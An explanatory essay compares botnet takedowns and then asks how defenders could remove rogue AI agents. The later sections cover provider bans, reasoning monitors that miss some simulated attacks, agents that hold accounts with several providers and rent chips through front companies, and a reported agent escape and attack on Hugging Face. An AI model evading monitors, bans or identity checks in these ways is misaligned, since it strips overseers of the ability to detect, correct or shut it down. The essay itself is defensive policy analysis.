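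By November 2009 the group had more than 300 member organisations and was sending lists of domain names to 110 domain operators, according to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009). The group sometimes shut down legitimate websites by mistake, though it restored them quickly. One of the names on the worm's list for 13 March belonged to Southwest Airlines, which had to redirect it to keep millions of infected machines from overloading its website.

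### The machines nobody cleaned

The group's members considered clean-up their biggest failure. Dark Reading's *Conficker Dead -- Long Live Conficker* reports that more than 6 million systems were still infected in April 2010. Because the worm's author had protected its updates with encryption, a defender who controlled a domain name could block instructions but couldn't send an order to delete the worm, so someone had to clean each machine separately.

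Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 2* (2009) explains that some internet providers used records from the sinkholes to identify infected computers. Several countries later set up national centres to help providers warn their customers and to offer free removal tools. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used sinkhole records from February 2009 to September 2014 to test whether these centres worked, and found no visible effect. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years, and infected machines seemed to be cleaned up even more slowly than old Windows XP computers were replaced.

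If the counts of 6 million and 1 million are comparable, the number of infections fell by about a third a year. They may not be, because researchers count internet addresses rather than machines, and one machine can appear under many addresses.

Asghari and his colleagues suggest that some providers saw no need to clean up a botnet that no longer did anything. But an abandoned infection is a sign that other attackers can use the machine too. The Register (2015) reported that about 284,000 of the remaining machines also carried GameOver Zeus, another botnet's malware.

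### Taking away the servers

Conficker's defenders had learned from an earlier failure. In late 2008 the spam botnet Srizbi lost its control servers when the company hosting them went offline. The security company FireEye then registered the backup domain names that the infected machines would contact, before the operators could. After about two weeks FireEye could no longer afford to continue, and the operators regained control.

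TrickBot's operators recovered from a takedown by a well-funded opponent. The botnet had infected more than a million machines since 2016, and criminals used it to prepare ransomware attacks. In October 2020 Microsoft obtained a US court order against its servers and worked with five partners to disable them. Within about a week, the coalition had disabled 120 of the 128 servers it had identified, including nearly all of the 59 that the operators had set up after the action began. TrickBot was still active again within weeks.

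The May 2025 operation against Lumma, a program that steals passwords, had a similar result. Microsoft had counted about 394,000 infected Windows machines in two months. It worked with American, European and Japanese authorities and several companies to seize or block about 2,300 domain names. Lumma's operators, who sold the program to other criminals as a service, restored much of that business within about two months.

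In both cases, the defenders could shut down servers faster than the operators could replace them, at least for a while. But the defenders had to keep doing this, because the operators could wait for them to stop.

### Ordering the malware to delete itself

Emotet spread through email attachments and sold access to infected machines to other gangs. In January 2021 police from eight countries took over its control servers. They used the botnet's update system to send infected machines a version that deleted itself that April. By November Emotet was back. The takedown had left in place an allied botnet, TrickBot, which helped Emotet's operators restart by installing a new version on machines TrickBot had already infected.

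The operation against QakBot targeted a botnet that had been active since around 2007, according to Shadowserver's *Qakbot Botnet Disruption* (2023). Ransomware gangs rented access from its operators, who had earned fees on about $58 million in ransoms over 18 months. According to an FBI agent's affidavit published by the US Department of Justice (2023), each infected machine had a list of 10 to 20 other infected machines that acted as relays. The relays forwarded messages through rented servers to the server that controlled the botnet.

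The FBI had broken into the administrators' computers and obtained the keys. It planned to proceed in four steps:

1. Identify the relays that were currently in use.
2. Order them to install an FBI module with a new key, which would lock the administrators out.
3. Have them send all traffic to an FBI server instead of the criminals' servers.
4. Tell each infected machine to download an uninstaller when it next called, which it did every one to four minutes.

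A judge approved the plan on 21 August 2023, and the operation began four days later. Authorities in seven countries took part. They seized more than 50 servers and about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency, but the Justice Department wouldn't say whether anyone had been arrested.

The share of infections the FBI removed is hard to determine. On the day of the announcement, Krebs on Security (2023) reported that the operation had removed QakBot from "tens of thousands" of the more than 700,000 machines the FBI had identified. That is between about 3% and 14%, but it probably understates the result. The affidavit counts machines that had an active infection at some point between September 2022 and June 2023, and their owners may have cleaned or replaced many of them before August. The warrant also let the FBI continue for 14 days, so the number of machines it cleaned may have grown after the announcement.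 Shadowserver's *Qakbot Historical Bot Infections Special Report* (2023) gives a total similar to the FBI's, but for July 2019 to August 2023.

The uninstaller removed only QakBot, so any ransomware or password stealer that a gang had already installed through it stayed on the machine. QakBot reappeared in December 2023, less than four months after the takedown, in a small campaign of fraudulent emails.

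### What the courts allowed

The QakBot warrant covered every infected computer in the United States, about 200,000 in all, and the owners had no say. Techdirt's *FBI, Federal Judge Agree Fighting Botnets Means Allowing The FBI To Remotely Install Software On People's Computers* (2023) objects that a five-page warrant containing little about probable cause let the FBI "search" them all. It also quotes an unnamed FBI source who said that victims would not be told. The affidavit, however, requests only a 30-day delay in notice, to keep the operators from destroying evidence or changing their methods, and says the FBI would collect victims' addresses to notify them.

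The FBI also promised in the affidavit not to collect the content of victims' files or messages, and it had tested both programs to check that they didn't affect anything else on the machine. Conficker's volunteers had no comparable authority to change other people's computers.

An American warrant doesn't give the FBI authority abroad. According to the affidavit, machines throughout the world would download the uninstaller, but the warrant applied only to those in the United States. QakBot's records listed infections in 230 countries and territories, but only seven countries took part in the takedown. Nobody seems to have complained much about a foreign police force deleting a criminal's program, but a government might object if the same method damaged a hospital's computers.

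### Volt Typhoon's routers

The China-linked group Volt Typhoon hid its traffic by sending it through hacked routers in American homes and small offices. Most of the routers were so old that their makers had stopped issuing patches. The FBI called this network the KV Botnet. Lawfare reports that it was active from at least February 2022, while MITRE's *KV Botnet Activity* dates it from October 2022.

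A judge signed the first warrant on 6 December 2023. According to the US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*, the FBI had found hundreds of infected routers in the United States. It planned to send them the malware's own delete command and then change settings to keep the hackers from returning. It had tested the command on every Cisco and NetGear model it had found in the botnet. A router without the malware wouldn't respond, so the FBI ran little risk of changing the wrong device.

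The protection was temporary. Restarting the router removed the malware, which existed only in memory. But according to a second affidavit from the US Department of Justice, a restart also undid the FBI's changes and left the router open to reinfection. A power cut could therefore remove the protection. Only replacing the router would have fixed the problem permanently.

The hackers noticed almost at once. *KV-Botnet*, by Black Lotus Labs, the research group of the backbone company Lumen, describes a burst of activity from 8 to 11 December. The hackers' server contacted 3,045 devices in about 19 hours of work, or 160 an hour, including about a third of all the NetGear ProSAFE firewalls on the internet. The main part of the botnet had averaged a little over 100 machines a month, so even if only one attempt in 20 had succeeded, the hackers could have replaced it in about 13 hours.

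Lumen made those infections useless by null-routing the control servers, first in mid-December and again in early January after the hackers had moved to backup servers. By the end of January the researchers had found no new control servers, and they judged the main part of the botnet inactive. The FBI's delete command had removed the hackers' existing routers from the botnet, but if Lumen had not blocked the servers, the hackers could probably have found enough other routers to replace them.

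Another part of the network, called JDY, survived. It searched the internet for possible targets. It shrank from about 1,500 devices to 650 by mid-January 2024, perhaps because the hackers were busy with repairs elsewhere. In June 2026 it was back to more than 1,500, according to Black Lotus Labs' *Expanded JDY IoT and SOHO botnet enables rapid vulnerability exploitation*. Paganini (2026), in *JDY Botnet Evolves After KV Takedown, Targets Military Networks*, notes that its operators were paying particular attention to American military networks.

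In November 2024 the security company SecurityScorecard saw Volt Typhoon again exploiting the same outdated Cisco and NetGear router models, according to ITPro's *The infamous Volt Typhoon hacker group is back*. Since the KV operation, the US government has disrupted at least two other botnets that served Chinese espionage, Lawfare reports. Customers of one had targeted the US Senate, hospitals and banks.

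### Arrests, sanctions and repeated raids

A botnet is less likely to come back if its operators are in prison. But many live in countries that won't extradite them. In 2023 the United States and Britain imposed sanctions on 18 people they linked to TrickBot, which made it illegal for American and British victims to pay them. In May 2025 American prosecutors charged a Russian with leading the QakBot group, but they couldn't arrest him because he was in Russia. They said his group had kept attacking companies after the takedown by other methods, including tricking employees into giving it access.

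Police forces have responded by repeating their operations. Operation Endgame, a joint campaign by European and North American police that began in May 2024, targets malware that criminals use to first get into a network. In May 2025 seven countries took down about 300 servers and 650 domain names and issued 20 arrest warrants. The targets included QakBot and TrickBot, years after the first operations against them. Another round that November took down more than 1,000 servers, but DanaBot, one of the May targets, reappeared in a new version the same month.

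Repeated takedowns may still be worthwhile. Suppose a gang earns $1 million a month, and each takedown stops it for three months and costs it $500,000 in new servers and lost customers. One takedown a year would cut its annual profit from $12 million to $8.5 million, and three would cut it to $1.5 million. Most gangs would then probably look for easier work. A state's hackers might carry on, because they aren't trying to make a profit.

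### Worms that remove other worms

Some people have tried to clean up infected machines without a court order, access to a control server or the owners' consent. In August 2003 a worm called Blaster was spreading through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched a month earlier. About a week later somebody released another worm, Welchia, which entered machines through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's patch and restarted the computer. Its author programmed it to delete itself in 2004.

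Welchia removed Blaster from many machines, but each copy also sent out a stream of test messages to find more machines, and nobody could tell the copies to slow down. This traffic clogged many of the networks the worm was supposed to protect. Air Canada's check-in system and the US Navy's internal network were among those affected.

The FBI's method avoids most of these problems. Its commands worked only on machines that already had the malware, and the FBI could stop sending them if something went wrong. Welchia entered any vulnerable machine, infected or not, but it could also reach machines that had no working control server, which the FBI's method can't do.

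Hajime, a later counter-worm that appeared in 2016, spread quietly through cameras and routers and closed some of the openings that Mirai, a hostile worm, was using. But like the KV malware, Hajime existed only in memory, so the openings returned when a device restarted. Owners also had to trust its anonymous author, who could have sent their devices new commands at any time.

### The cases compared

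It is often unclear when defenders discovered these botnets, so the times to action in the table start from the first known activity. Several of the other figures are rough.

| Case | Time to action | Main parties | Infections removed | Time to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker, 2009 | About 10 weeks | Over 300 organisations, 110 domain operators | None directly; over 6 million left a year later | No known return after April 2009 |
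| TrickBot, 2020 | 4 years | Microsoft and five partners | None directly; 94% of known servers disabled | Weeks |
| Emotet, 2021 | 6 to 7 years | Eight countries | Probably most machines still connected | 10 months |
| QakBot, 2023 | 16 years | Seven countries | At least tens of thousands, of 700,000 recorded | Under 4 months |
| KV Botnet, 2023–24 | 14 to 22 months | FBI and Lumen | Up to hundreds of US routers | Two days to first attempt, which failed; 11 months to new activity |
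| Lumma, 2025 | Under 3 years | Microsoft, authorities on three continents, several companies | None directly; 394,000 recorded before the action | About 2 months |
| DanaBot (Endgame), 2025 | 7 years | Seven countries | No public figure | 6 months |

A coalition's size doesn't predict how well it does. The coalition against Conficker was the largest, yet it left millions of machines infected. The FBI and one backbone company shut down the main part of the KV Botnet within weeks, though that botnet was far smaller, which made the job easier.

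Deleting the malware may have delayed the operators longer than taking only their servers or domain names. Emotet and QakBot, whose malware was deleted, were gone for about four to ten months, compared with weeks for TrickBot and two months for Lumma. With so few cases, this could be chance. Conficker is an exception, since its author never returned even though the defenders had deleted nothing. That author had earned much less from the botnet than its size allowed and may have given up.

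Nearly all the takedowns came years after the malware first appeared. Defenders had a head start only against Conficker, whose author had hardly begun to use the botnet.

### What decided the outcome

Most of these takedowns were possible because the botnet had a single point of control. The FBI could reach every connected QakBot machine because they all received commands through the same few relays. Conficker's defenders could block it while its machines had to contact certain domains for updates, but not once the machines could update one another. Removing the malware took more than control of the channel. The FBI could delete QakBot because it also had the botnet's keys, but the Conficker group controlled only the domains and couldn't remove the malware from infected machines.

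Only defenders with legal authority could use such an opening. No amount of computing power would have given the Conficker volunteers the right to change millions of strangers' computers. But even with legal authority, defenders couldn't stop operators who lived beyond the reach of the police from coming back, or use a warrant to make owners replace their old routers.

A lack of money decided the outcome only against Srizbi, when FireEye ran out of funds. More resources might have helped in other ways. Members of the Conficker group told the Rendon Group that six months would have been far too long to spend analysing the worm's code. The Conficker group also made mistakes in its daily lists, and many members worked nights and weekends. AI agents could analyse malware and check such lists much faster, and might reduce the time, often years, that investigators need to find a botnet's weak point.

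This means that a majority of compute helps defenders most when they can find a weak point in the hostile system, such as a control server. Without a weak point, they have to clean machines one at a time, as with Conficker. An AI agent that can plan for itself may not need to call a control server.

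## Removing hostile AI agents that are already at large

A botnet's machines usually sit idle after police seize its control servers, but an agent that loses a server can make a new plan, such as switching to a backup, renting another machine or breaking into one. If nobody directs the agent, police have no operator to arrest, though they could still arrest the people who knowingly rent chips to it or handle its money.

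But agents need a large AI model for every decision, which is a weakness that botnets don't have, because a bot is a small program that runs on almost any office computer or old router. An agent can call a hosted model, which a company runs on its own servers for customers with an account, or run its own copy of a model's weights on AI chips. Defenders can cut off access to either the account or the chips, but the two require very different work.

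| | Botnet | Agents that call a hosted model | Agents with their own weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they run on | Almost any computer | Almost any computer, plus an account | Machines with AI chips |
| If they lose a server | Wait for the operator | Can look for another | Can look for another |
| Central point to cut off | Control servers or domain names | The model's provider | Often none |
| Removal from a distance | Possible with the botnet's keys | Rarely needed, since the program is useless without a model | Needs access to each machine |

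### Agents that call a hosted model

The provider of a hosted model has more control than police who seize a botnet's servers, because the provider can read every request the agent makes and stop answering. Anthropic stopped GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage group, from using Claude this way.

First, though, the provider has to notice the hostile agent. Since the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI has used an AI monitor to read its agents' reasoning and alert staff to dangerous behaviour, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

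Anthropic ran a similar monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks designed to test it. The monitor caught eight of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time. More compute would let Anthropic run the same monitor more often, but that would probably do little to catch those 20.

An agent can also prepare for a ban by opening accounts with several providers. Suppose it has five accounts, and each provider has a 20% chance per day of noticing and banning it. If the providers work separately and the agent can't open new accounts, it loses its last account after about 11 days on average. If the first provider to notice immediately warns the others, the agent loses all five in about a day and a half.

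After that, the agent could switch to an open-weight model. As long as those models are several months behind the best closed ones, switching would make the agent less capable. The few companies that host the best models can therefore weaken an agent even when they can't stop it.

In July 2026 US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a large developer to slow or shut down a system. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the developer, not the department, would carry out the order. The developer would have to keep the ability to refuse requests, block accounts, reduce the system's compute or turn it off.

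The bill was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. It therefore might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, which began inside a test of a model that OpenAI hadn't released. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, doubts that the government could use such a power quickly enough to stop an intrusion. He also says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that companies might meet the legal minimum and do no more.

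### Agents with their own copy of the weights

A developer can't shut off agents that run their own copy of a model, so defenders have to find the chips the agents are running on. A cloud company can shut down a rented machine almost at once if it knows which customer is a front for the agents. If the agents have hijacked a machine, its owner can disconnect it and reinstall the software. Owners of AI chips have a good reason to look for hijacked ones, because at $2 an hour each one costs them almost $50 a day in lost rent, while the owner of an infected router loses hardly anything.

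The FBI removed QakBot from many machines by sending a command that the malware was built to obey. Independent agents may have no such command. But agents that work together need some way to communicate, as those that attacked Hugging Face did, and defenders who find the channel may be able to trace the agents through it.

A takedown also has to be thorough, because any copy that survives can multiply again. If defenders remove a fraction *f* of the agents and the rest double every *d* days, the population returns to its old size after *d* · log₂(1/(1 − *f*)) days. With a doubling time of a week, removing 90% of the agents gains the defenders 23 days, and removing 99.9% gains them 70. If the agents had been running on 10,000 chips, METR's benchmark, and each used one chip, removing 99.9% would leave ten. Those ten might die out on their own if agents need a minimum number of partners to grow,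 as in Crawley and Tanaka's model. Otherwise, the defenders have ten weeks before the population recovers to patch the machines that the agents used and find out who rented them chips.

### Hunter/killer AI and digital vermin

There may be too many copies of a hostile AI to find one by one. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American think tank RAND, told Vox (*How to kill a rogue AI*, 2026) that people suggest "wild options" for this situation without asking whether they would work. Vermeer examines several of them in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He assumes a rogue AI is spreading around the world and is about to cause a catastrophe, and he considers only measures with global reach that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone.

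One is "hunter/killer" AI, which would spread from machine to machine, find the rogue AI and delete it. Another is "digital vermin", an idea of his colleague Edward Geist. These programs would also copy themselves everywhere, but they would use up the computing power the rogue AI needs by running pointless calculations.

Both apply the compute-majority argument in its purest form, because they don't depend on patches, police or the cooperation of owners. The hunters' main advantage is that they could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal its compute machine by machine. Vermeer thinks this might be enough, "assuming that capability is practically tied to available compute capacity". This assumption is the first premise of the hopeful argument, and he doesn't claim to know that it is true.

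His main doubt is whether a hunter can be both effective and under control. A rogue AI acts without restrictions, so a restricted hunter may lose to it, but an unrestricted one may become a second rogue AI. Compute can make up for some of the handicap of restrictions. If the exchange ratio is 5 and the hunters have 15 times as much compute as the rogue AI, people could accept safeguards that make the hunters up to two-thirds less effective. But no amount of compute would be enough if the safeguards ruled out something the hunters needed to win. And if the hunters went rogue, they would start with data centres full of chips, far more than an escaped agent would have.

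Hunting also reverses the roles of attacker and defender. The rogue AI now defends the machines it has taken, and it can patch the flaws that a hunter would use to get in. If software eventually favours the defender, as Buterin expects, the rogue AI would have trouble capturing new machines, but hunters would have just as much trouble recapturing the ones it already held. Physical access would then matter more than compute, since an owner can always unplug the machine.

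If vermin take half the computing power of every machine in the world, the rogue AI has half as much as before, but so does everyone else, so the ratio between them doesn't change. The defenders gain an advantage only if they can keep the vermin out of their own data centres. Like the Welchia worm, vermin would also slow down the systems of innocent organisations, such as hospitals and power companies. Vermeer suggests building in an off switch for use after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find it first.

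### Shutting down the internet

Cutting the connections between machines could stop a rogue AI from spreading and coordinating its copies. Vermeer considers three ways to do it.

The companies that run the internet's backbone could all withdraw the routes that direct traffic. This would make nearly all of the internet unreachable, but many of these companies are outside the United States, and automatic systems might undo the change.

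The domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses, looks easier to disable. Twelve organisations operate its central "root" servers, and nine of them are based in the United States. But other servers store copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.

The third way is to disconnect the cables. There are more than 600 active or planned undersea cables and over 1,000 exchange points where networks meet. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchange points and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and the private networks of large companies would still work.

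All three would at best contain the rogue AI, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet. A shutdown would disrupt banks, emergency services and factories. It would also prevent a majority that owns most of the world's compute from using its data centres to send patches to a hospital or search the hospital's network for intruders.

### Nuclear explosions in space

The most extreme option is to explode nuclear weapons above the atmosphere. Each explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions.

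Even then, many data centres might survive, because a windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse tenfold. The power grid is more vulnerable, but people need it too, and they would also lose computers and telephones needed to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war. If defenders know where the AI is running, Vermeer thinks cutting the power to those data centres would be better.

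He considers hunters and vermin more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown, but still highly speculative. He concludes that preventing such a crisis matters most, and that governments should agree on a joint response in advance.

### An exercise with an unknown attacker

In 2025 RAND also tested how a government might choose between such responses. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

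In the first turn, a cyberattack took over vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control, which had spread around the world and begun to seize factories. Nobody knew what the agents wanted.

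The players' choices in the first turn depended mostly on whom they suspected. If China was behind the attack, they thought the United States should treat it as an act of war and move forces to deter China from attacking Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks, which the United States could hardly ask for while mobilising against China.

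The players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever the attacker was. They suggested strengthening the defences of essential services and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they didn't know which systems were most at risk, or whether the government could shut down only some of them. They favoured more aggressive action because they feared another attack.

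Once they knew about the agents, players in every run wanted to be able to counterattack but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many thought the agents had already spread too far for any response to work well.

The designers decided how far the agents had spread, so this pessimism is little evidence about real agents. The difficulty of attribution is more realistic. The players learned the source after a week, while identifying the source of the much smaller attack on Hugging Face took 11 days. The players also wanted a private channel to China about rogue AI, and the US government announced one in September 2026.

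### Checking who rents the chips

Cloud companies could make it harder for agents to get chips by checking who their customers are. The strictest US rule took effect on 19 November 2026, but it is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies from restricted countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* puts the threshold at about 750 H100s and lists China, Russia and 20 other countries.

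A front company for rogue agents could avoid the licence by registering in any other country. Even a Chinese front company could stay below the threshold by renting 10,000 chips from 14 unconnected data centres. The rule may still help indirectly. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) advises data centres that they may have to learn who their customers' customers are, which they would need to know to find agents hiding behind an intermediary.

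The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department used to say its export rules didn't cover renting out computing power, and that it had supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals.

An earlier proposal by the department, from 2024, was better suited to dealing with rogue agents. It would have required American cloud companies to verify which customers were foreign and record their names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses. CDT's *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* supported the aim of stopping malicious use but objected to collecting so much personal data and giving it to the government without a court order. Identity checks do seem to hinder agents, since models struggled with them in AISI's RepliBench tests, but those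 models date from early 2025 or before.

### Tracking and disabling chips

Chips could also report where they are. The Chip Security Act, a US bill against smuggling, passed a House committee 42–0 in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* cites the bill's supporters as saying that it requires location checks. But ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reports that the bill doesn't force companies to build in tracking technology or a remote off switch, and lets them count some existing security practices towards the requirement.

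Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in December to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. It was not yet law.

A location check could reveal that a smuggled chip is in the wrong country, but it wouldn't expose agents that rent a chip in an ordinary data centre, because that chip is where it should be. To stop those agents, defenders would need control over whether the chip runs. In 2024 CNAS proposed chips that stop working without a valid licence, which could deprive agents of computing power even if nobody knew where the agents were. Axios reports that versions of this technology exist but aren't yet secure enough against a determined attacker.

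Such a system would take years to have much effect, because it would have to be in all advanced chips, and owners already have millions without it. It would also be a new target. A hostile AI or a government that took control of the licensing system could switch off the defenders' chips and keep its own running.

### Warnings and plans

Companies can warn each other without new hardware, but current bills set long deadlines for reporting. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about a dangerous incident, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The Kill Switch Act would allow 15 days for a report to Homeland Security. In the example of an agent with five accounts, a warning after seven days would have less than half the benefit of an immediate one. Whichever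 department received the report would still have to warn the other providers.

Governments and companies can agree on much of the rest before an emergency, including who may order a data centre to disconnect, which services must keep running, and how a cloud company should treat a request from a foreign government. The officials and analysts in RAND's exercise thought the United States had not done this work. They also wanted a way to communicate that didn't depend on ordinary networks, because agents that controlled the telephone system could block an order to disconnect or send a false one.
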